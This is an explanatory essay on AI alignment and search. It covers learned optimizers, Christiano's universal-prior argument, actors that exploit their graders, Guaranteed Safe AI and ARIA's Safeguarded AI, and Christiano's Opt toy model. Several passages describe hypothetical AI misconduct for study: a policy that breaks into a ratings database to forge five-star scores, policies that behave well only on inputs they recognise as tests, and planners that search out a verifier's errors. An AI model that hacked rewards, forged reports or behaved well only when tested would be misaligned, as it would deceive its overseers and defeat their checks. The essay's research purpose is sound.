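Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is 100x. If training uses all of P for stored rules, ten situations get 1,000 bits each, but a thousand situations get only 10 each. If it uses all of P for the ability to search, x is 100 and every situation gets 100 bits, however many there are. With these figures, internal search gives each situation more bits than stored rules do when there are more than 100 situations.

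A preference for short programs could have the same effect. A list of every turn through a long maze takes a lot of space, while a program that solves any maze is fairly short. A search for short programs might therefore find the general solver even with only one maze as a training example.

To illustrate the last step, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors, all of which are red in training. An agent that seeks red things would then score as well as one that seeks doors. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent that seeks red things may navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door. They also compare training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. They call the analogy evocative but say it would not survive intense scrutiny.

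"Risks from Learned Optimization" offered theory instead of examples, and described the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers (trained models that are themselves optimizers) as very poorly understood. Training methods such as gradient descent improve a network in small steps, so they may never reach an internal search procedure that only becomes useful once most of its parts are in place.

Two of their suggestions affect runtime. Penalizing running time should discourage internal search, because it favours networks that rely on rules worked out during training. Building tree search into the system by hand might also help, since the network would gain less from learning its own. If so, hand-written search could make the learned component safer, though the search would still need an evaluator that stays reliable under search.

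### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

Christiano has given an extreme version of the same argument using Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every possible computer program. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. The method discards programs whose output conflicts with the data so far, and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. It would need unlimited computing power, so it serves as a model of perfect search over programs.

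Some short programs simulate a whole universe from simple physical laws, and some of those universes could contain intelligent beings. The beings might realize that somebody elsewhere is using Solomonoff induction, and that one of its hypotheses is a program that simulates their universe and reads its output from a place they control. They could write the data that the user has already seen there, so that the hypothesis continues to match the data. At an important moment, they could switch to predictions that lead the user to do what they want.

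This matters only if the beings' program has at least comparable weight to the honest one. The honest program must describe the user's universe and then use more bits to pick out the user's data from everything else in it. Christiano argues that the beings could save some of those bits by concentrating on data that feed into important decisions. If their program were ten bits shorter overall, it would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the honest one, but nobody knows what the real difference would be.

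Cotton-Barratt had expected selection to push a system's goals towards something reasonable, but said this example surprised him and made him less sure. Taylor used it to argue that a brute-force search for good reasoning rules can produce an unaligned AI, so a competitive aligned system needs another way to find such rules. She reports that Christiano mostly agrees and favours theoretical work on the problem, though not quite the kind MIRI does. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so the example is little evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong, but it does show that a system's perfect predictions so far don't prove that its later ones will be honest.

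### Search as a way of building systems

Alex Flint's *Search versus design* compares two ways of engineering something. Designers build it from parts they understand, while searchers specify an objective, let a computer try a great many candidates, and keep the best. Flint's objection to search does not depend on hidden goals.

Flint imagines needing a program that sorts lists of integers, where a single mistake would kill people. A neural network seems well suited to the task because correct training examples can be generated without limit. But however many tests it passes, there will always be longer lists and larger numbers that nobody has tried. Before trusting the network with lives, Flint would want to take it apart and write down what each piece does, which would mean reconstructing the explanation that comes with a program written by hand.

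Designers produce that explanation as they go. In Flint's model, they alternate between construction, which gets something to work, and factorization, which divides it into parts that each have a simple and accurate description. A programmer can use a database without knowing where it stores each bit, because "rows" and "tables" are enough to predict what it will do. Search leaves out factorization. Most programs that do a given job are tangled, and a search that scores only performance doesn't favor the few tidy ones.

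Flint sees a further obstacle in a problem Christiano described. Suppose people who don't know Newton's laws train a model to predict the positions of the planets. They can check its predictions against the sky. If they also want it to explain the motion, they can only reward explanations that sound plausible to them, and may end up with a model that is good at sounding plausible. Flint considers this a compelling case against building sophisticated systems end to end with an evaluation procedure and blind search.

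He proposes automating design so that it, like search, can use growing computing power. He sees no fundamental problem with using search where it is safe, and expects a well-designed AI to search for explanations of what it observes and for plans that achieve its goals. A hand-written planner is therefore compatible with his view, as long as people understand the system around it.

Christiano replied that design was being "badly outperformed by search (in AI)". He thought AI designers might eventually close the gap, but that it was wiser to prepare for search continuing to outperform design. Another commenter suggested that the gap depends on where the search takes place. In Go, programs that use search beat those that don't by a wide margin. But MuZero, which learns its own model of the game, only somewhat outperforms AlphaZero, whose designers supplied the rules. Designing the upper level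 of a system by hand might therefore reduce performance only slightly.

A researcher who works on hand-coded learning algorithms argued that even if people understand every part of an AI when they switch it on, they may no longer understand it after it reads a book. In his experience, the alignment problems remain very hard even when the learning algorithm is understandable.

### Agents that look for their grader's errors

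In 2022 Alex Turner criticized designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's only goal is a high score. He argued that such an actor is looking for the grader's errors, because the plans with the highest scores are likely to be ones the grader misjudges. This can happen without the actor tampering with any equipment, even if the grader is a formula or a prediction of what wise people would conclude after thinking for 5,000 years.

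Turner illustrates this with two schoolboys. One boy's mother has given him the goal of doing what she would rate as working hard, while the other boy's goal is to work hard. At first they behave alike. As the first boy learns more about his mother, he finds that she has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans a little higher if they involve being near the teacher. If the boy became superintelligent, he might find that a meaningless scribble on a blackboard makes his model of her return a rating of ten million, whereas the scribble would not help the other boy work hard.

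The problem is no easier for simple goals. A grader for planting flowers is as vulnerable to a superintelligent actor as a grader for human values, so Turner blames the design rather than the goal. He is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He allows exceptions, such as a grader that approves a few listed plans and scores everything else zero, which leaves nothing to exploit. This would protect the travel company if it kept to an approved list of itineraries, but not if people wanted a good plan that they could not have specified themselves.

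This applies to Christiano's amplification if the trained agent's own goal is to earn a high rating from the amplified overseer, but not if ratings are used in training to shape an agent that ends up with other goals. Turner recommends training agents to care about the intended goal itself, such as hard work or diamonds. These agents would still compare plans, but only a few at a time, and would choose which ones to consider. He says he rarely considers more than three himself. A commenter added that an agent can ask what would happen if it generated every plan and took the top-scoring one. A sensible agent would foresee that this method would probably select a plan that fools it, and would choose another method.

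Turner argues that an agent with good values would not be trying to find terrible mistakes, though it could still make one. An agent with the wrong values would still be dangerous, and he does not claim to have found a way to get the benefits of search without its risks.

One commenter read this as a refusal to build systems that search for high-scoring plans. The commenter thought this would be fine if planning turned out not to be useful, or if everyone could be persuaded to give it up, but that otherwise somebody would have to make planning safe. Dai likewise argued that an AI that doesn't maximize would lose a fair fight against one that does. Turner thought the opposite, because a maximizer spends computing power on finding plans that fool its evaluator, and then more on defending the evaluator against them.

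If Turner is right, the safer design is also the faster one. Hubinger and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since the best programs for Go, chess and shogi in 2019 all relied on extensive tree search. But the rules of those games determine who has won, so a program that searches harder for a win is still pursuing what its user wants. The same may not be true of a travel planner, because no such rules define a good trip.

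Dai also pointed out that people already reason in roughly the way Turner recommends, yet still fall for scams and invent dangerous ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as the society does, and would then come across as many dangerous ideas. Turner answered that in most such cases someone else had been optimizing the idea to win converts. Dai thought many of these cases began with people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves.

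## The view that explicit components are the part that can be made safe

Turner and Dai disagreed about how an agent should think when it chooses a plan. Other researchers would leave the agent's thinking alone and check its plan before anyone acts on it. They think a written checker makes an untrustworthy network safe to use, because people can read a written algorithm and sometimes prove it correct, which they can't yet do for a large neural network.

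Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue for a bold version of this view, in which powerful hardware runs only proof-carrying code, meaning software that comes with a formal proof that it will meet stated requirements. An AI may write the code and find the proof, but it may not write the proof checker. A checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to its input. Finding a proof is far harder, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but nobody has to trust the AI that finds it, because even a deceitful AI can't get a false theorem past a correct checker.

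*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) describes a wider family of designs. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with three components besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system, or a single output, meets the specification according to the world model. The AI itself can be opaque. Dalrymple and colleagues think testing can't give the same assurance, because it covers only the inputs testers try, and a system might recognize a test and behave well only until it ends.

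### What each part has to deliver

The world model has to answer questions about outcomes. Without one, a program could confirm that an itinerary contains no forbidden airline, but not that the customer will reach Lisbon on time. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

- At level 0 there is no model, and assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data.
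- Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2 is a learned generator of causal models, which people test by seeing whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature.
- Level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.
- Level 5 needs no model, because the specification covers every possible world.

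A model doesn't have to predict everything. For human behaviour, it can list actions people might take without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for each one.

Specifications range from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Level 1 is a panel of human judges, and level 2 is a text that a black-box AI interprets. Level 3 consists of hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties. A level 4 specification is logical at the top but relies on neural networks to recognize some concepts. Level 5 combines parts that an AI wrote and people audited, and level 6 is a comprehensive specification written by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a specification at any level can, in principle, be satisfied completely. They rule out scores without an upper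 limit so that a system gains nothing by continuing once it has met the requirement.

The verifier has the longest scale, from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from improvised trials to automated attacks that examine the system's internal states. At levels 6 and 7, the tests would cover every possible input if they ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered when the tests stop. Level 9 gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. A high level in one part can't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator limits the probability of failure in the simulator, but not in the real world.

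### One booking, from proposal to payment

Suppose the travel company writes a specification with three clauses. The trip must cost no more than €500, the probability of reaching Lisbon by 13:00 on Tuesday must be at least 95 per cent, and any night away from home must include a bed. Its world model contains fares, delay records and connection rules. The timetable feed has no information on whether passengers on the one-change itinerary have to collect their bags and check in again, so the model allows for both.

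The planner first proposes the two separate tickets for €90. The verifier rejects them because they leave the customer on a terminal floor overnight. The planner then proposes the flight with one change for €310. According to the model, the chance that the customer misses the connection is at most 1 per cent if her bags go straight through and at most 6 per cent if they don't. The chance that the second flight lands too late is at most 3 per cent. Adding the two risks gives a valid upper limit even if the delays have a common cause. The limit is 4 per cent if the bags go straight through and 9 per cent if they don't. The verifier has to cover both cases, so it rejects this itinerary too. The direct flight for €420 has a 3 per cent risk and passes. The verifier issues a certificate, and the payment system, which accepts no booking without one, buys the ticket.

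If the bags would have gone straight through, the customer has paid €110 only because the company didn't know that. This is lost quality, as defined earlier, rather than runtime overhead, and a better timetable feed would remove it. Runtime overhead depends partly on how many proposals fail. A planner that lists the cheapest trips first may send the verifier many plans in a row that skip something required.

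The guarantee also weakens as plans get longer. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, the guarantee is 94 per cent for a six-step booking but only 37 per cent for a hundred-step plan. They therefore suggest verifying shorter stretches and monitoring the system as it runs. If a strike made the delay records useless, the monitor would detect the mismatch and hand the booking to a trusted backup, such as a human travel agent.

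### Claims about the cost

Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of speed from replacing neural networks with verified programs. They think networks learn better than other software, because training can improve them in small steps, but have no special advantage once training is over. If somebody can extract the algorithm a network has learned, ordinary code should run it about as efficiently.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated tool that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm it found. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set. This does what Flint wanted for the sorting network, but addition has a short algorithm and an exact definition, and nobody knows whether understanding a customer's email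 has either. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe the inner workings of language models as far too messy for easy verification.

They would also accept a large alignment tax. They ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, and want all sufficiently powerful hardware to run only code that comes with a proof. This proposal would stop unaligned systems from running, whereas Christiano wanted the tax to be low enough for aligned systems to compete with them.

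Dalrymple and colleagues argue more modestly that the cost per system should fall, because developers could reuse a good specification and verification method, whereas they have to repeat a thorough set of tests for each new system. They claim that guaranteed safe systems could remain competitive, but give no measurement of runtime overhead.

Planning may be the easiest component to bring into the scheme. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an automated planner can verify its own work, because it can construct plans that reach the goal and satisfy a formal specification. Classical planners assume that facts are either true or false and that each action has a known result, but extensions handle uncertain worlds, some with guaranteed bounds. Such a planner needs no separate check of its plans, but it still needs a model and a specification, and most of the objections concern those.

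### The gap between the model and the world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to machines in the physical world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Its engineers formally verified that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

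Dalrymple and colleagues found encouragement in the improved safety of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while modern theory has brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Dickson would call the engineers' calculations estimates. He accepts rough estimates of how often an AI system will fail, but objects to calling them guarantees.

An older objection is that the next revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes this warning from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who also doubted that anyone could prove a real general AI safe, as opposed to an imaginary one with infeasible computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection about physics that current theories seem completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains.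 They concede that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

Nora Ammann, another co-author, replied to the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, any proof that relies on that limit holds as long as the temperature stays below it. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't.

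The travel company's model, with its two possibilities for the bags, works this way. Keeping such a model narrow enough to be useful is difficult. A model that allows every flight to arrive at any hour is sound, but no itinerary would pass. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and declined to be a co-author, finds it "risible" to claim that anyone can build models that are both sound and informative for the cases that matter. Another commenter asked Ammann how to make a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a verifier would need in order to show that an AI won't manipulate people.

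Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI that could reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This seems right, but the AI's model might be an opaque network, and a guarantee needs one that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that readability and accuracy may conflict where human behaviour is involved.

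Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring a system as it runs, but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is a fair objection to the word "guarantee", but the guarantee holds only while the model behind it is accurate, and monitoring is a way to find out when the model no longer is.

The argument over DNA synthesis shows that the feasibility of a safety proof depends on what it has to prove. Dickson took the aim to be a proof that a given sequence is harmless, which he thought would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single minimal cell covered 20 minutes. Omohundro answered that he had only meant a machine that provably refuses any sequence missing from a list approved by a biosafety board. That is far more feasible. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also describes an AI that verifies whether a sequence's risk stays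 below a set bound, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, so Dickson's reading had some basis in the paper.

### The gap between the specification and what people want

An approved list gives the verifier an exact rule, but no exact rule exists for many things people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The rule could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but checking that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network.

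The travel customer asked for a journey that isn't gruelling. The company replaced this with a rule requiring a bed for any night away, and a planner that looks for the cheapest itinerary meeting the rule might book a dormitory bunk an hour from the airport. The company could instead train a network to classify journeys as gruelling or not and use its output in the specification, as level 4 allows. The proof would then show only that the network classifies the itinerary as not gruelling, and the planner would be searching for trips the network misclassifies, as in Turner's account of actors and graders. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system it governs is good at planning or optimization.

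Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to narrow the gap. Engineers can sometimes specify the whole system more easily than its parts. For example, nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but a rule against collisions is much easier to write. Engineers can also deliberately make a specification stricter than necessary. AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalize what a system should do, but this doesn't protect the customer if the company proves that her trip satisfies the wrong clauses.

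In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified tools, but says that building them instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Omohundro disagrees, holding that an AI which accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve anything people want solved. But customers rarely have a formal problem, so something still has to translate their requests into one. A commenter asked what share of economically valuable work AI could do if it were limited to tasks whose solutions people can verify formally. The answer would largely settle how much less competitive that limit would make AI.

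### Finding proofs for large systems

Even with a good model and specification, the verifier may fail to find a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that there is no safe alternative to looking for one. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every situation a set of axioms allows has a proof from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, some allowed situation violates it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find that situation. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the proof is short enough to find. The lack of a proof also doesn't show that the real system is unsafe, since the axioms may allow situations that never occur.

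They are optimistic because a proof often splits into parts. Searching separately for two proofs of length n takes about 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ attempts, compared with 2²ⁿ for one proof twice as long. For n = 20, that is about two million attempts instead of a trillion. Programmers already divide their code into functions they can reason about separately, and AI was getting better at finding proofs. By 2022, a system from Meta could prove 82.6 per cent of MetaMath's theorems. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI trained only on mathematics and computer science, with no way to act except through a theorem prover, could do much of this work without posing a serious risk.

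A learning algorithm that people can read may still learn things they can't understand, as the researcher with the hand-coded learning algorithm pointed out. His objection is a reason to doubt that a transparent algorithm will make a learning system safe. It applies less to a verifier that inspects each output, because the verifier can check an output without tracing how the AI produced it. But the objection applies again if the company also lets the AI learn the world model or the specification.

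### Safeguarded AI

Hatfield-Dodds called the whole research programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was already funding projects that could test the idea. ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to finish at the end of 2027. One group of teams was to build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking certificates. Another was to train AI systems to use the tools, and a third was to apply them to physical systems. ARIA hoped the results would help create a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying gatekeeper.

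Much of this plan has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled the main competition for the machine-learning work shortly before applications closed. He thought that probably no team would have been chosen, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. It said rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. If such AI is openly available, a gatekeeper protects much less, because anyone can run a comparable model without one.

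Dalrymple told the *Guardian* in January 2026 that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He thought the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*. Ammann has since succeeded him as director, and he remains as technical adviser. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

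The tools are still under development. Ammann describes a database that would accept a theorem only with a valid proof and would let many AI agents search for proofs in parallel. A team on one of the remaining physical projects has interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are correct, including code on Android devices and software that contains AI agents. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

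The thesis contains no measurements of the tools or of the runtime overhead of a system built with them. Its best practical evidence comes from HACMS, an earlier US military research programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann notes that the effort of writing such proofs has scaled poorly with system size, and she hopes AI will change this.

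ARIA attributes its change of direction to the pace of AI, not a failure of the method, so the change is little evidence about whether the original plan would have worked. But it has moved the programme towards problems whose specifications are easier to write. A requirement that nobody gets in without valid credentials is much clearer than a requirement that a journey not be gruelling. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the specifications and assumptions will increasingly be what people have to trust. She wants AI to help write those too, and lists it as an open question how much AI can help if it isn't itself aligned and reliable.

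## A formal test of the cost: aligning a perfect optimizer

None of the views described so far includes a proof of how much performance alignment sacrifices, because real AI systems are too messy for anyone to derive a figure. In *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (June 2019), Christiano replaced the real system with an imaginary one that is simple enough to analyse mathematically. He asked whether anyone could use it to build an aligned AI that performs as well as an unaligned one.

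### A box that always finds the best string

The imaginary component is a box called Opt. It takes a program U that gives a score to every string of n bits, and returns the string with the highest score:

Opt(U) = argmax U(x), over all x in {0,1}ⁿ.

Opt uses only n times as much compute as running U once. The travel planner had 729 million possible itineraries, so 30 bits are enough to number them all. Trying every 30-bit string takes about 1.07 billion evaluations, while Opt would find the best itinerary using only as much compute as 30 evaluations.

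Opt would also make SAT solvers unnecessary. If U gives 1 to an assignment that satisfies every clause and 0 to any other, Opt solves a problem with a million variables with as much computation as a million checks. Most computer scientists think no real algorithm can do this in every case. Christiano agreed with Dai that anyone competing with a system built on Opt therefore has to use Opt too, as a black box.

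A string of bits can encode a program, so Opt can also search for programs. This makes it a crude model of machine learning, which searches for network weights that score well.

### An unaligned AI from two calls

Christiano's benchmark is an unaligned AI that uses Opt only twice. Its builders first record data from many sensors, including a reward channel.

1. They call Opt to find a program M that predicts the recorded data well. M serves as the model of the world.
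2. They call Opt again to find a policy π that earns a high reward when it interacts with M.

Suppose the reward is the customers' average rating, out of five. An honest policy earns 4.6 per trip. Another policy earns nothing for the first hundred trips while it gets access to the ratings database, and then records a 5 for every trip. Over 1,000 trips, the honest policy totals 4,600 and the dishonest one 4,500. Over 10,000 trips, the totals are 46,000 and 49,500. If M predicts that the break-in will work, Opt will choose the dishonest policy over the longer run, because the score includes only the ratings.

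Better database security would delay the break-in, but over a long enough period breaking in would still be worthwhile. Christiano worries that a policy with a long horizon and a reward channel that is hard to influence may competently acquire influence over the world to gain access to that channel.

He wanted the aligned version to be just as effective at acquiring influence, but to use that influence to give people security and time to reflect, while continuing to follow their instructions. It also had to meet his standard for overhead, which allows a constant factor at worst.

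### A policy that answers questions

Christiano hoped to use Opt to find a second policy, π⁺, that answers questions using all the knowledge encoded in π. People could then ask π⁺ what to do. Its advice would draw on whatever makes π effective, but π⁺ would also have enough information about human preferences to remain correctable.

He used "everything π knows" to mean roughly what an ideal reasoner would conclude from learning that π earns a high reward. For example, if π always routes passengers through Madrid, the reasoner could infer that connections there are reliable. It could also infer that the ratings server has a security hole if π keeps sending requests there, and π⁺ should report the hole when asked.

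The plan needs a score U that rewards π⁺ for good answers and an argument that some suitable π⁺ is only slightly more complicated than π, but Christiano had neither. If π⁺ needed twice as many bits as π, finding it would take at least twice as many evaluations.

With ordinary machine learning, he would have trained π⁺ by amplification. But amplification has no single fixed objective for Opt to optimize, because each agent's training depends on judgements the previous agent helped to make. Each round would need its own call to Opt, so a hundred rounds would take a hundred calls, while the benchmark would still need only two.

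Christiano saw one possible exception. If copies of a policy half its size oversee each new policy, the sizes double from round to round, and the early rounds cost little. A final policy of n bits then takes

n + n/2 + n/4 + … < 2n

evaluations. For a million bits the total stays below two million. If each policy were instead only 1,000 bits longer than the one before, reaching a million bits would take 1,000 rounds and about 500 million evaluations, or 500 times the cost of the last call alone.

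The factor of two counts evaluations and assumes that they all take the same time, but each evaluation also has to run the overseers. If running a policy takes time in proportion to its size, and a hundred half-size copies judge each candidate, one evaluation takes 51 times as long as running the candidate alone. That is still a constant factor, provided larger policies don't need more overseers. The overseers also have to judge a policy twice their own size in every round without letting errors build up, which is a harder condition to meet. Christiano mentioned the scheme only in a reply to Dai, and thought it more likely that a solution would avoid anything like amplification.

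When amplification uses real training instead of Opt, the current network can help compute the reward for its own next small update, so nobody has to train a separate series of agents. Dai asked how anyone would know that an update that makes the network better at its task doesn't make it worse at judging. Christiano proposed training on a mixture, for example half the task itself and half the smaller questions that come up in judging it. He acknowledged that those questions change as the network does, and that learning both must not be much harder than learning the task alone.

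### Why Opt cannot go inside Opt

Dai suggested that complexity classes could describe the obstacle, and Christiano agreed. These classes group problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with their size. Three of them matter here.

- P contains the problems that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³.
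- NP contains the problems where a program can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is slow. Asking whether a list of clauses has a satisfying assignment is such a problem.
- Σ₂P contains problems of the form "is there an x such that every y passes a quick check?" One quick check of x is no longer enough, because y can take exponentially many values.

Opt solves problems in NP, since it finds a string that passes the check if one exists. Testing whether a policy ever behaves badly is one such problem. The tester defines U(x) as 1 if the policy behaves badly on input x and 0 if it behaves well, and a single call to Opt finds a bad input if there is one.

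Finding a policy that behaves well on every input is a problem in Σ₂P. The alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris explained in the comments why Opt can't solve it. U would have to score each policy by its result on its worst input, and finding that result takes a call to Opt. But U has to be an ordinary program, which can't call Opt.

Suppose policies and inputs are both 20 bits long. Testing one policy takes 20 evaluations. If Opt could run inside Opt, finding the policy with the best worst case would take about 20 × 20, or 400 evaluations. Without nesting, the designers could test every policy with a separate call, but that takes 20 × 2²⁰, or about 21 million evaluations. They could also find a policy that does well on all the bad inputs known so far, search for a new bad input, and repeat. This may work well in practice, but in the worst case each new input rules out only one policy.

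The obstacle depends on Opt being a black box. If someone found an ordinary program that did what Opt does, designers could put that program inside U.

### Refusing to run a policy that fails

Shlegeris pointed out that one extra call to Opt still provides some safety. The designers get a policy by whatever method they like, use Opt to search for an input on which it behaves badly, and don't run the policy if the search finds one. The worst outcome is then a system that does nothing. A travel agent that never books anything is safe but not competitive, so this is a way to avoid disaster but doesn't solve Christiano's problem.

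The commenter Ofer doubted that the search would catch a deceptive policy. Opt might return a program that is itself an optimizer, just as Hubinger and colleagues feared training might. If such a program could identify an input on which people can test its behaviour, it would have an incentive to behave well on that input.

Christiano replied that this would be fine, because people want a policy that behaves well on every input, and the search will find any input on which a policy behaves badly. Ofer asked whether this requires a single program that can recognise bad behaviour on any input, because he doubted that anyone could write one. Christiano said that this was the hope, though he expected to get most of the program from Opt instead of writing it by hand. He added that people who can't recognise bad behaviour on a given input will also have trouble defining the right goal.

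Christiano's logic seems right. The search is exhaustive, so a correct test would catch any bad policy. But the argument then depends almost entirely on the test, which in the travel example would have to distinguish a real five-star rating from a forged one.

The toy model also makes testing easier than it is in reality. A policy could behave well until its input contains the prime factors of some enormous number. Ordinary testers couldn't produce that input, because nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers. Opt would find it in about as many evaluations as the input has bits. Christiano listed the ability to search for bad inputs among the ways Opt is the easier case.

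A real network's policy might be so thoroughly obfuscated that inspecting its weights doesn't help either. ARC's overview notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be obfuscated so that no efficient observer can learn anything about it except its inputs and outputs. This is one reason ARC plans to record structure during training. Opt returns the finished policy in a single step, so there is no training process during which to record it.

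### What a proof of impossibility would be worth

Christiano was happy to work on the problem even if it had no solution. An impossibility proof would give researchers practice with such arguments. They would also learn what a solution in more realistic cases must look like, and whether such a proof could ever be strong enough to guide decisions or convince a sceptic.

He thought a proof for Opt would be only slightly bad news for machine learning, because the small steps of real training may be easier to align than one perfect search. But he didn't expect them to be much easier. A single training step resembles generating some options and keeping the best, and it would be surprising if people could align the step but not that simpler procedure.

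He would have been more worried by failure on a slower version of the problem, in which Opt tries every string and takes 2ⁿ evaluations. Anyone can build that box, and designers may look inside it and change it. A sequence of calls is also much less of a handicap, because the last call dominates the bill even if each policy is only one bit longer than the one before:

2ⁿ + 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ⁻² + … < 2 × 2ⁿ.

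Searching for a policy with a good worst case still takes a lot of computation. With 20-bit policies and 20-bit inputs, trying every pair takes about a trillion evaluations, compared with about a million for trying every policy once. Christiano wrote that he would feel relatively pessimistic about aligning machine learning if researchers couldn't compete even with this benchmark.

Dai doubted that anyone would find an impossibility proof even if alignment were impossible. Such a proof would have to show that every design has a flaw, and there may be no short argument for that. He compared this to cryptography, where individual researchers find flaws in ciphers and the whole field competes to design good ones, but nobody knows how to prove that every cipher above a certain speed must be insecure. Christiano answered that when a design problem is impossible, there is often an argument for why,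 though he granted this isn't guaranteed. Dai's point seems stronger, given how long cryptographers have gone without such proofs. It also means that years without an impossibility proof would be weak evidence that a solution exists.

### Whether to ignore the cost at first

Dai proposed starting with the easier task of using Opt to build any aligned AI, regardless of how many calls or how much data it takes. If researchers can't do that, a competitive version is probably impossible or beyond them. It would also be useful to learn that nobody can decide whether a proposed design is aligned.

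Christiano objected that the competitiveness requirement narrows the search and makes an impossibility argument easier to construct. Without it, he wasn't sure what would count as a solution, for example whether a fast imitation of a human would be allowed. He thought such schemes were worth working out but not a priority, because he didn't expect their difficulties to resemble those of the original problem.

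Dai replied that a human imitation might have selfish goals. He also wasn't sure what would count as a solution to Christiano's own problem, and pointed out that anyone who wrote that down could then delete the efficiency requirement. The criticism is fair because the post defines Opt exactly but describes the aligned AI only in words, and proving that such an AI is impossible would require a definition of it. Dai suggested working out in detail how to run amplification or debate on Opt and then trying to decide whether the result is aligned, which would at least show how much of the difficulty comes from the limit on calls.

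### Work since 2019

Nobody appears to have published a solution to the Opt problem or a proof that none exists, but researchers have made progress on related questions.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post, examines which problems various training schemes could solve if the human could do anything in P and the trained models were perfect. It shows that a form of amplification can solve the problems in PSPACE, which need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, extends this to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Both classes contain NP and Σ₂P, which fits Christiano's view that Opt alone doesn't provide an efficient way to run amplification.

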